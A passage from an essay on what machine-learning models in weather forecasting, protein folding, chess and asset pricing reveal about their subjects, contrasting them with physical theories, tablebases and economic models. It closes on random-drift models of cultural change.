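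Removing storms from the training data is a stricter test. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues retrained the network FourCastNet on data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above, then tested it on Category 5 storms. Its forecasts were much too weak. But when they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network could forecast strong storms there with some skill, because it had learned from those in other oceans. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* calls this kind of transfer "translocation" and examines it in the unprecedented rain that fell on Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast predicted well. So these networks can apply what they learned about one region to another, which a table of local weather patterns could not do. The equations go further, since they give the wind for a pressure difference that has never occurred anywhere.

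*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) assesses forecasts of a cyclone's position separately from forecasts of its strength. The study covers 178 cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and 2025. For the 41 storms of 2025 that could be compared, WeatherNext 2 forecast the storm's position better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in about 90 per cent of cases. But the peak winds it forecast were too weak, and the central pressures were too high.

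The network did preserve the relation between wind and pressure. Stronger storms have lower pressure at the centre, and the rank correlation between the two variables was −0.83 in the network's storms and −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses. This is impressive because training had scored each variable separately at each place and never directly rewarded the right combination. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that it doesn't show the network has learned a physical mechanism. For a series of storms that hit Britain in February 2020, *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* found that errors in physically related variables were less closely correlated in GraphCast and Pangu-Weather than in ECMWF's model. If a model calculates the wind from the pressure, an error in the pressure will usually cause an error in the wind, so the weaker correlation suggests that those two networks linked the variables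 more loosely.

The predicted winds are weak partly because the ERA5 archive underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. WeatherNext Cyclones also learned from a dedicated database of past storms, and its developers claim that it predicts intensity better than specialised regional models despite its coarser grid. If they are right, better data can correct much of the error without new physics.

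### Protein folding

Biochemists also have a theory of why a protein takes the shape it does. Around 1960 Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues used chemicals to unfold ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 amino acids, and break the four sulphur bridges that help hold it together. When they removed the chemicals, the enzyme folded again and worked. Its eight sulphur-bearing amino acids can pair up in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways, and the chain had re-formed the right set of pairs without help. Anfinsen concluded that a protein's sequence determines its structure in its normal surroundings, and that this structure has the lowest free energy, a quantity that combines the energy of an arrangement with its disorder.

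Free energy also determines how often a protein takes each shape. If shape A has a free energy lower than shape B by Δ*G*, then in equilibrium

(molecules in shape A) / (molecules in shape B) = exp(Δ*G*/*RT*),

where *R* is the gas constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At body temperature a difference of 20 kilojoules per mole, a modest amount for a protein, makes A about 2,300 times as common as B. A difference of zero makes the two equally common.

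In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that Anfinsen's hypothesis doesn't explain how the chain finds its shape among the vast number of possibilities. Even if each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, trying every shape at ten trillion a second would take more than 10²⁷ years, but many proteins fold in less than a second. Levinthal inferred that folding follows particular pathways, and that a protein might stop at an easily reached shape whose energy is not quite the lowest. Most biochemists now think that partly correct shapes have lower free energy, which guides the chain towards the right one.

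DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's folded structure but not the pathway by which it folds. It compares the protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, because a change in one often requires a matching change in the other. These paired changes help the network estimate which parts lie close together and calculate the position of every atom. In a blind contest in 2020, its typical error along the protein's backbone was about a tenth of a nanometre, less than the width of a carbon atom.

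AlphaFold produces a series of rough structures as it calculates, but these aren't stages of real folding. In 2022 Carlos Outeiral and colleagues compared such intermediate results from several programs, including AlphaFold 2, with laboratory evidence about how proteins fold. The programs did worse than a simple rule based on features such as chain length, and their intermediate structures didn't match those found in experiments. AlphaFold has largely solved structure prediction but hasn't answered Levinthal's question.

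AlphaFold might still have learned Anfinsen's part of the theory. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued in 2022 that it has learned an approximate energy function and needs the related sequences mainly to find the right region to search. They withheld those sequences and gave the network candidate structures for a protein, some nearly right and some badly wrong. AlphaFold's confidence in its output ranked the candidates by quality at least as well as the best existing methods did. So the network can recognise a good structure for a sequence even without evolutionary information.

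However, a network could rank structures well without having learned their energies. Natural proteins reuse many of the same arrangements, so a network that has learned which arrangements usually go with which sequences would produce much the same ranking. Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of network by changing the physics while leaving most of the familiar pattern in place.

Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill did this with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how other molecules attach to proteins, and three similar systems. In one test they used an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. They replaced the amino acids around the ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the atoms that hold the ATP in place. The programs still put the ATP there. When they instead filled the pocket with phenylalanine, which is bulky and leaves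 little room, the programs still tended to put the ATP there, sometimes with overlapping atoms. Even a roughly correct energy function would have penalised this heavily.

Proteins that switch between two folds provide a natural version of the same test. Lymphotactin, an immune protein, spends about half its time in each fold, so the free energies of the two are nearly equal. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues generated more than 500,000 structures for such proteins with several versions of AlphaFold. They found both folds for about a third of the proteins whose structures were probably in the training data, and for only one of seven proteins outside it. AlphaFold 2's confidence also did not distinguish low-energy structures from high-energy ones, which is direct evidence against reading it as an energy. Roney and Ovchinnikov's result seems to hold for ordinary proteins with one stable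 fold, which make up most of the training data.

Some of what AlphaFold lacks may matter little to a biologist who only needs a structure, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what a mutation will do. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* criticizes AlphaFold for replacing the step at which understanding would have happened. But biochemists still have the physical theory and can use it to check a predicted structure or to simulate how the protein moves.

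### Looking inside the models

Failures like these show where a network departs from a theory, but not what it computes instead. Researchers have started to look inside weather and protein models to find out. Theodore MacMillan and Nicholas Ouellette analysed GraphCast with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites GraphCast's internal activity as combinations of a few features from a long list. Some features responded to tropical cyclones, others to sea ice, the seasons or long bands of moist air. When the researchers weakened or strengthened a cyclone feature during a forecast, the predicted hurricane changed in a physically plausible way. GraphCast therefore uses that feature to forecast hurricanes, which a correlation alone would not have shown.

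For proteins, Elana Simon and James Zou used the same method on ESM-2, a network that learned to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They found many features that match known biology, such as binding sites and common structural units. But Zhidian Zhang, Sergey Ovchinnikov and colleagues concluded in 2024 that ESM-2 predicts which amino acids touch largely by storing pairs of short sequence patterns that tend to occur together in evolution. They became suspicious because predictors built on such networks gave physically impossible structures for some shortened versions of proteins. So a network can have features that look physical and still make its predictions from evolutionary statistics.

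Such findings tell us about storms or proteins only if we also have evidence connecting the network to them. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a lack of such evidence, which she calls link uncertainty, is the main obstacle to learning from a network, rather than the network's opacity. She contrasts a network that detects skin cancer in photographs with one that supposedly infers people's sexual orientation from their faces. Doctors already have good evidence that the look of a mole is related to cancer, so the first network can help them understand which moles are dangerous. Nobody has comparable evidence about faces and orientation, and the second network may have picked up on hairstyles or camera angles.

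The GraphCast study gives a causal account of part of GraphCast. To explain hurricanes as well, a meteorologist would have to show that real storms depend on the quantity the feature tracks, which she could check using the equations of the atmosphere. Knowledge of atmospheric physics also helped MacMillan and Ouellette recognise the feature. Liu and colleagues mention this reliance on prior knowledge as a limitation of their own work on orbits, because they could find forces inside their network only by looking for them.

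## Chess, where the rules are known but good play has no theory

A chess player knows the rules of chess more exactly than a biochemist knows the forces on a protein. The rules give every position a definite value, meaning that either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. This result goes back to a 1913 paper by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

Count a White win as 1, a draw as 0 and a Black win as −1. The rules give the value of a finished game. For any other position *p*,

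*v*(*p*) = the largest *v*(*q*) if White is to move, or the smallest *v*(*q*) if Black is to move,

where *q* runs over all the positions that one legal move can produce. The rules on draws stop games from going on forever, so this formula fixes the value of every position. Nobody knows the value of the starting position, though most experts expect a draw.

In some games the same calculation leads to an explanation. Suppose two players take turns to remove one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Working up from an empty pile gives:

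| Counters left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | loses | wins | wins | wins | loses | wins | wins | wins | loses |

The player to move loses exactly when the number of counters is a multiple of four, because her opponent can always bring the number taken over the two turns to four. Anyone who understands this can play perfectly, even with a million counters, and explain why each move is right.

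Players have found no such rule for chess as a whole, and there are far too many games to work through them all. In 1950 Claude Shannon estimated that a move by each side allows about 1,000 possibilities, so a game of 40 moves each could go 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, ways. Many of these games pass through the same positions, but John Tromp has estimated that there are still about 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time any method needs to find a position's value grows exponentially in the worst case as the board gets larger. Their theorem does not rule out a shortcut on the ordinary board, since its size is fixed.

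### A complete record of right moves

With only a few pieces left, computers can carry out the whole calculation and store the results in an endgame tablebase. They work backwards from the end:

1. List every position with the chosen pieces, and mark those in which the player to move is in checkmate as lost.
2. Mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
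3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

Captures and promotions lead to endings with different pieces, so programmers build the tables for those endings first. They also learn how many moves the win takes by recording the round in which they mark each position.

Tablebases now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. These endings contain about 424 trillion positions, and the most widely used tables take up about 18 terabytes. The longest forced win, with a queen and pawn against a rook, bishop and knight, takes 549 moves if the players ignore the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé said a grandmaster would play one six-piece win of more than 200 moves no better than someone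 who had learned chess the day before.

Grandmasters can struggle even with only four pieces on the board. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson built a table for the ending of queen against rook, which textbooks called an easy win for the queen. The American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat a computer that used the table to defend, but he failed to win within fifty moves. He studied the ending, tried again, and won on the fiftieth move.

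Some endings do have an explanation that people can use. Suppose White has a pawn on b4 and a king too far away to help it. The pawn's path to b8, where it would become a queen, forms one side of a large square with corners at b4, b8, f8 and f4. If Black is to move and her king can step into this square, it will catch the pawn. A king on g4 can do so, but a king on h4 is one move too late. The rule works because the game has become a race between the pawn and Black's king, decided by which needs fewer moves.

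Nobody has found a comparable quantity that improves steadily over the course of a 549-move win. For hundreds of moves the stronger side captures nothing and makes no progress that a grandmaster can recognise. Each move is right because every alternative lets the opponent hold out longer or escape, and the proof is the whole tree of replies. A person can even use the table to answer Woodward's kind of question, such as what would happen if the pawn stood one square further on. But they have to look up each answer separately, because the table doesn't provide a few variables from which they could predict the next one. The British grandmaster John Nunn drew practical rules for rook endings from early tablebases, roughly as Kepler drew his laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's observations.

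### Playing well without calculating

Conventional chess programs examine many possible continuations before each move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) asked how much of that calculation a network could replace. They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, to estimate the moving player's chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced 15 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to reproduce the estimates. The transformer rates each legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without calculating any replies.

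The network takes up about a gigabyte at four bytes per weight. That is far less than the seven-piece tablebase, and the network can play from any position. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess in blitz, where each player has a few minutes. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, and nearly all of their starting positions were absent from its training data.

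Stockfish solved 99.8 per cent of the puzzles. Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest two reasons: people resign lost games, while programs play on, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also received only the current position as input, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw.

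More strangely, the network could fail to finish games it was winning. Because its training data rated every forced mate as a 100 per cent chance of winning, a smaller version of the network chose a mate in five over a mate in three, and such a network may keep switching between winning plans without completing any. Both moves have the same value in Zermelo's sense, so even perfect values would not give the network a plan for finishing the game. The researchers fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top moves once the game was clearly won, and the published rating therefore includes a little help from search.

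Networks have since improved. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that treats each of the 64 squares as a unit and adapts to the way chess pieces move. The design raised the rating of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, by more than 100 points and helped it win tournaments against Stockfish. A version with 79 million weights predicted human players' moves with 57.1 per cent accuracy, making it more accurate than a network over four times as large. A network can succeed at predicting the moves people play, or at finding the moves they should play, without explaining why a move is good.

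### Human concepts and look-ahead

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so any resemblance between its internal concepts and human ones would not come from imitation. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for concepts such as king safety, material balance and whether a player can capture the enemy queen. They tried to predict each concept's value from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. They succeeded at least partly with many concepts, most of which became much easier to predict after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Predictions of the threat score used by the chess engine Stockfish improved at first but got worse as AlphaZero grew stronger, perhaps because AlphaZero had come to assess threats differently from the human-designed formula. McGrath and colleagues call their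 results correlations, which cannot show that AlphaZero uses a concept to choose its moves.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network that proposes Leela's moves looks ahead. In one of their puzzles, White puts a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network foresees the mate, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. The researchers replaced the network's activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly different position. Across 22,500 puzzles, replacing the activity on the square of White's second move reduced the odds of the right first move by enough to lower a 50 per cent probability to about 13 per cent. Most other squares had much less effect. A simple predictor could also identify White's second move from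 the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy.

This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. But Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In 83 per cent of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network could use information up to seven moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and considered several lines. This behaviour depended strongly on the position.

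The network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles an earlier layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described was still working in these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change solved 519 more but made the network fail 129 that it had solved before. A bias towards safe moves therefore seems to be a large part of the cause, though Sandmann and colleagues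 did not trace how the network implements it.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined one mistake in more detail. White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. A bishop on d3 protects the queen, and Black's rook on f7 can't recapture because Black's knight on g7 is in the way. A newer Leela network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and ranked a pawn capture higher. When the researchers changed the network's activity as if the rook defended h7, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3 per cent, so part of the real reason for the move was affecting the network's choice. But when they removed White's pawn from g2, the probability rose to 91.7 per cent. An explanation of the network's choice therefore has to include the g2 pawn, even though that pawn has nothing to do with why the queen move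 wins.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes for familiar concepts can't find an idea that no human player has had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract new ideas and teach them to people. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with lines it considered and rejected. They then looked for a list of weights *c*, with as few large entries as possible, such that

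*c* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *c* · *z*ₜ⁻

at every step *t*, where *z*⁺ is the network's internal activity along the chosen line and *z*⁻ its activity along a rejected one. Such a *c* measures something that the chosen line has more of. The researchers kept a candidate only if examples of it helped another network to improve in similar positions, and if it carried information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

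Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took a test in three phases. They first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied further puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new ones. Each player saw between 36 and 48 puzzles. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that the players' scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points between the first phase and the last.

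All four players improved, but the samples are small. If the puzzles were spread evenly, each phase had 12 to 16, so a gain of 6 points is about one extra puzzle. The score also measures agreement with AlphaZero, so a player may improve by learning its general style without learning a particular concept. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would help separate these two effects. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

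The players learned the concept from examples, without being told what it was. In one position, most players would take a pawn or piece on h5 with a rook and continue the attack on Black's king. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the board, and say it is hard to label without oversimplifying. A grandmaster who learns it may expect such moves in new positions, which meets de Regt's test of intelligibility, but she still has no general principle for deciding when to retreat.

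### Two senses of explaining a move

In *On Method*, Benzon places chess with asset prices among the systems that have no explanatory theory. The obvious objection is that people invented the rules of chess and know all of them. This objection relies on a view of explanation close to Hempel's, in which explaining a fact means deriving it. The rules and the formula for *v* imply the value of every position, and Kitcher could add that a single pattern of argument yields all these values.

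Benzon's classification makes more sense if explaining a move means giving a reason that a person can grasp and apply elsewhere. This differs from deriving the move from the rules, since computers have completed that derivation for seven-piece endings and grandmasters still can't say why the moves work. Some parts of chess do have short explanations that people can grasp and reuse, such as the race between king and pawn and the mate on h7. But players lack a set of principles that covers most positions and follows from the rules, as the relation between wind and pressure follows from Newton's laws.

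On either reading, chess belongs with protein folding, which Benzon counts among the systems that have an explanatory theory. Comparing chess to asset prices is misleading because no known set of rules governs how investors behave.

The known rules also make proposed principles unusually easy to test. In an ending with seven pieces or fewer, the lowest possible error is zero, so a researcher can check a principle against the tablebase and measure exactly how complete it is.

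## Models of asset prices and cultural change, where no theory is agreed

Financial economists have no agreed theory of asset prices, but they do agree that a chance to make money without risk won't last, because other people will soon notice it and their buying and selling will remove it. In 1976 the American economist Stephen Ross worked out what this implies for share prices.

### A few common factors

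Ross's arbitrage pricing theory assumes that the return on a share is

*r* = *E* + *b*₁*f*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*f*ₖ + *e*.

Here *E* is the return that investors expect. Each *f* is a surprise that affects many companies at once, such as a jump in inflation, and each *b* measures how strongly the share responds to it. The last term, *e*, is news about one company. An investor who holds hundreds of shares can ignore *e*, because good and bad news about individual companies roughly cancels out. She can't escape the common factors in this way. Ross concluded that only exposure to these factors earns a higher expected return:

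*E* ≈ safe rate + *b*₁*λ*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*λ*ₖ,

where each *λ* is the extra return for one unit of exposure.

Suppose there is one factor and the safe rate is 2 per cent. A large portfolio A has an exposure of 1 and an expected return of 8 per cent, while portfolio B has an exposure of 0.5 and an expected return of 6 per cent. A mixture of half A and half the safe asset also has an exposure of 0.5, but its expected return is only 5 per cent. An investor could borrow and sell £1 million of this mixture, buy £1 million of B, and expect to gain £10,000 a year with almost no risk. As more people do this, B's price rises until its expected return falls to 5 per cent.

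The theory doesn't identify the factors, so economists have looked for them in the data. An older model had a single factor, the return on the market as a whole. *Is financial economics still economics?*, an extract from Cowen's book, recounts how Eugene Fama and Kenneth French showed in 1992 that exposure to the market did not explain differences in expected returns. In their replacement model, each factor is the return on a portfolio. The size factor, for example, is the return on small companies minus the return on large ones. A widely used version has six factors: the market, size, value (how cheap a company is relative to the value in its accounts), profitability, investment, and momentum (the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well).

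### A model with 360,000 factors

Didisheim, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *APT or “AIPT”?*, keep Ross's principle but drop his assumption that the factors are few. They build their model from monthly returns on US shares between 1963 and 2023:

1. They take 130 characteristics of each company that earlier researchers had linked to returns, and rank the companies on each characteristic every month.
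2. They draw 130 random weights, use them to add up each company's ranks, and take the sine and cosine of a multiple of the total. This gives two new characteristics, and 180,000 draws give 360,000.
3. They turn each new characteristic into a portfolio that buys companies with positive values and sells companies with negative ones. The return on that portfolio is a factor.
4. They use the latest 360 months to find the combination of factors with the best balance of return and risk.
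5. They hold that combination for one month, record its return, and repeat the calculation with the window moved forward.

The weights on the factors in step 4 are

*λ* = (*z***I** + average of **FF**′)⁻¹ × average of **F**,

where **F** lists the factor returns in a month and **I** is the identity matrix. With 360,000 unknown weights and only 360 months, many combinations fit the past perfectly. The penalty *z* settles the choice by favouring small weights.

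Between 1993 and 2023 the largest model had a Sharpe ratio of 3.7, compared with 0.8 for the six-factor Fama-French model. The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average yearly return above the safe rate, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. At a standard deviation of 10 per cent, a ratio of 3.7 means a return of 37 per cent a year above the safe rate. The largest model's pricing errors were 54.8 per cent smaller than those of the six-factor model. Pricing errors are the gaps between the returns that a set of test portfolios earned and the returns the model implied.

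The large model keeps some of its gain even without extra data about companies. When Didisheim and colleagues gave it only the five company characteristics behind the six-factor model, its Sharpe ratio was still between 1.93 and 2.50, depending on the penalty. The six-factor model adds its factors together, whereas the large model's random features let the effect of one characteristic depend on all the others.

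If a few forces drove the 360,000 factors, it should be possible to summarise the factors. Didisheim and colleagues tried this with principal components, the combinations of factors that capture as much of their variation as possible.

| Components kept | Sharpe ratio | Pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 2.9 | 0.31 |
| All | 3.7 | 0.22 |

Leaving out components that contribute very little to the variation makes the model worse at predicting returns. This is evidence against Krakauer's expectation that large models will contain regularities with only a few dimensions, at least for this model and this way of looking for them.

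The model is nevertheless smaller than the figure of 360,000 suggests. In 360 months of data, the factors can have at most 360 independent components, so 360 numbers, together with the old returns and the random draws, determine all the weights. The model works roughly by comparing each company with similar companies over the past thirty years and buying it if those did well. This rule fits in one sentence, but applying it requires the whole record of past returns, much as a chess player needs the tablebase.

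Cowen asks what intuitions 360,000 factors could support. The individual factors support none, because each comes from a random draw, and replacing the sines and cosines with other standard functions only lowers the Sharpe ratio to between 3.0 and 3.5. Didisheim and colleagues look for economic meaning in the combined portfolio instead. When its return for a year is one standard deviation above average, industrial production is predicted to rise by about 3 per cent over the next three years. Economic conditions over those three years account for about 25 per cent of the variation in its returns, compared with 5 per cent for the Fama-French portfolio. This suggests that the portfolio reflects what investors expect of the economy, but doesn't show why they value one company above another. Didisheim and colleagues note that Fama and French's factors also came from patterns in the data rather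 than economic theory, so the smaller model isn't more explanatory just because its factors have familiar names.

A real investor probably could not achieve the ratio of 3.7. It relies heavily on very small companies, whose shares are costly to trade, and the calculation deducts no trading costs. For the roughly 400 largest companies alone, the ratio is about 1.6. Researchers also discovered many of the 130 characteristics after 1993, so an investor in that year would not have known to use them. The Fama-French factors also benefit somewhat from hindsight, so the comparison between the models is more reliable than either figure alone. Of the four researchers, Bryan Kelly works at the investment firm AQR Capital Management and Semyon Malamud is a consultant to it.

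### Timing the market with twelve months of data

In an earlier paper, *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) used random features on a different problem, predicting next month's return on the US stock market as a whole. Critics have mostly attacked this earlier model, and their results don't automatically apply to the factor model.

| | Factor model | Market-timing model |
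|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Didisheim and colleagues | Malamud and colleagues |
| Decision | Which US shares to hold | How much to invest in the US market |
| Starting data | 130 characteristics of each company | 15 measures, such as inflation and the market's latest return |
| Random features | Up to 360,000 | Up to 12,000 |
| Months of training data | 360 | 12 |
| Sharpe ratio | 3.7 | About 0.4 |

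In his lecture slides *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) advises economists to use the largest model they can compute. He argues that a small model is preferable only if it has the correct form, and that no model does. He uses double descent to explain why a model with 12,000 features and 12 monthly observations need not fail. The fitting procedure picks the smallest coefficients that fit all 12 observations exactly. These coefficients shrink as he adds features, so the forecasts vary less.

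Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, found the result hard to believe and worked out what the model does. When a model of this kind has more features than months, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in its training window. The weights depend on how similar each past month is to the present one. With thousands of random features, the similarity of two months is approximately

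exp(−2*d*²),

where *d* is the distance between their values on the 15 original measures. A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 0.98, and a distance of 1 gives 0.14.

Most of the 15 measures change slowly, so within a single year the most similar month is usually the latest one. The model therefore gives most weight to recent returns and predicts that the market will keep moving in the same direction. When the measures fluctuate more, all the distances grow and the model takes a smaller position. Nagel calls this a volatility-timed momentum strategy. He imitated it by giving the latest month's return a weight of 12/78, the month before 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then dividing the total by the variance of the measures. His rule did at least as well as the model with 12,000 features. Controlling for the rule removed about two-thirds of the model's abnormal return (its return beyond what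 exposure to the market would explain), and the rest was statistically insignificant.

Nagel also tested whether the model had learned from its data that momentum pays. First he altered the market's returns so that losses tended to follow gains. The model still bet on momentum and lost money. Then he restored the true returns but replaced the 15 measures with artificial series. These kept the size of every surprise in each measure but randomized its direction, which destroyed much of the information about future returns. The model's abnormal return per unit of risk fell only from 0.255 to 0.228. His tests resemble the ones that filled a protein's binding pocket with the wrong amino acids, in which a model also kept giving its usual answer after researchers had removed the reason for it.

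In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud reply that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings. They discuss how complex models learn from small samples and distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity. According to Nagel, they also ran a placebo test with artificial measures that changed as slowly as the real ones, and the model no longer worked. But their artificial measures fluctuated by a constant amount, so the model could not adjust its bets to volatility. Nagel's own test kept the changes in volatility, so it is a better test of his explanation.

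Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, report that Kelly and Malamud now regard strategies based on the volatility of the measures as a more accurate summary of the model. If so, the two sides agree that volatility matters but disagree about whether the model learned that from the data. Guo and colleagues offer a simpler summary, the market's average return over the past 12 months. When they let the model select its own penalty, it selected the largest one available in 48 per cent of months, which reduces the forecast to that average. Elmore and Strauss (2025) found that the forecasts of a heavily penalised version had a correlation of 97.5 per cent with the average. None of the versions Guo and colleagues tried has had a better Sharpe ratio since 1975 than holding the market.

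A better model of the same type might still work. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, compares forecasts from random features with a forecast of zero. He shows that random features cannot beat the zero forecast when the penalty is below a certain level, however predictable returns are. They usually can above that level, though the penalty must be larger for signals that are weaker or whose relation to returns changes over time. A trading strategy he built on this result did well on US data. Nagel himself says his findings don't rule out a benefit from complexity.

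He is also more favourable to the factor model. With 12 months of training data, it too might mostly follow recent returns, but with 360 months it can find similar companies from decades ago, and its Sharpe ratio rises from 1.9 to 3.7. The market-timing model, by contrast, does best with its shortest window, which is odd for a model that is supposed to learn from data.

The Stanford economist Jonathan Berk made a more basic objection, calling the market-timing work "virtually useless" because its predictions don't show what drives returns (Lee, 2025, *AQR's Hard to Believe Study Spurs Clash*). That is a fair description of the forecasts, but Nagel's analysis shows that economists can sometimes explain the model itself. Its formula has 12,000 coefficients but can be summarized in one line, which ninety years of test results had not revealed.

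### Predictors that weaken after publication

Unlike research on planetary orbits, research on share prices can change what it describes, because investors can read it and trade on it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured the profit from trading on each of 97 characteristics that researchers had found to predict share returns. They compared three periods: the years covered by the original study, the years between then and its publication, and the years after publication.

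The average profit was 26 per cent lower in the middle period and 58 per cent lower after publication. A strategy that earned 10 per cent a year in the original study would therefore earn 7.4 per cent in the middle period and 4.2 per cent after publication. Nobody could have read the paper in the middle period, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26 per cent as the most that could be due to researchers picking out lucky patterns. They attribute the other 32 points to investors who learned of the strategy and traded on it. In support of this, profits fell less for strategies using shares that are risky or expensive to trade.

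Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller studied 241 predictors of share returns in 39 countries and found in 2020 that the United States was the only country where the predictors reliably weakened after publication. This makes luck in the original studies a less likely cause, because a spurious pattern should fail everywhere, even though American researchers mostly used American data. It also shows that investors' reactions depend on how easily they can trade. As Lucas argued about government policy, a regularity in people's behaviour may change once somebody acts on it. A model of share prices that many investors adopt is likely to lose some of its accuracy for the same reason.

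### A century of novels

People who choose a book or a baby name also respond to what others have chosen. One of the main examples of cultural change in *On Method* comes from *Macroanalysis* (2013), in which the literary scholar Matthew Jockers studied roughly 3,000 nineteenth-century English-language novels. He described each novel by about 600 measures of its themes and style, such as how often it used common words. He then linked the novels that were most alike and had a computer draw a map of the links. The map placed the novels in roughly chronological order from one side to the other, although Jockers had not included their dates.

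Benzon concludes that the novel moved in a definite direction during the century, but that nobody has yet been able to say what it is. Jockers's model has far fewer parameters than the factor model but is no easier to interpret.

However, a map like this could appear even if the novel had no overall direction. If the typical novel changed by one unit a year, each time in a direction chosen at random from 600, then after 50 years it would be about √50, or 7, units from where it began, and after 100 years about 10. Novels written close together would resemble each other more than novels written far apart, so a map of similarities would sort them by date. Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein calculated in 2018 that about 60 per cent of the variation in a long random walk like this lies along a single axis. If the novel had moved steadily in one direction, it would be 50 units away after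 50 years and 100 units away after 100. A simple way to distinguish the two cases would be to measure whether the distance doubles when the time doubles.

Independent evidence points to at least one real trend. In 2012 Ryan Heuser and Long Le-Khac of the Stanford Literary Lab counted words in 2,958 British novels from roughly the same period. Abstract words for social values, such as "modesty" and "virtue", became steadily rarer, while concrete words for colours, numbers, parts of the body and physical qualities became more common. Heuser and Le-Khac suggested that novelists were turning from small communities, where everyone shared standards of conduct, to crowded cities. This trend may be part of the direction Benzon asks about, though nobody has shown how much of Jockers's map it accounts for.

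### Random copying and baby names

In *Random Drift and Culture Change* (2004), Alexander Bentley, Matthew Hahn and Stephen Shennan took random change seriously as an explanation, using a model from population genetics. Suppose *N* babies are born each year and no name is better than any other. Each baby's parents usually copy the name of a randomly chosen baby from the year before, but with a small probability *μ* they invent a new one.

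Individual names come and go in this model, but the number of common and rare names settles down. If *θ* = 2*Nμ*, the expected number of names whose share of babies lies between *x* and *x* + d*x* is approximately

*θx*⁻¹(1 − *x*)^(*θ*−1) d*x*.

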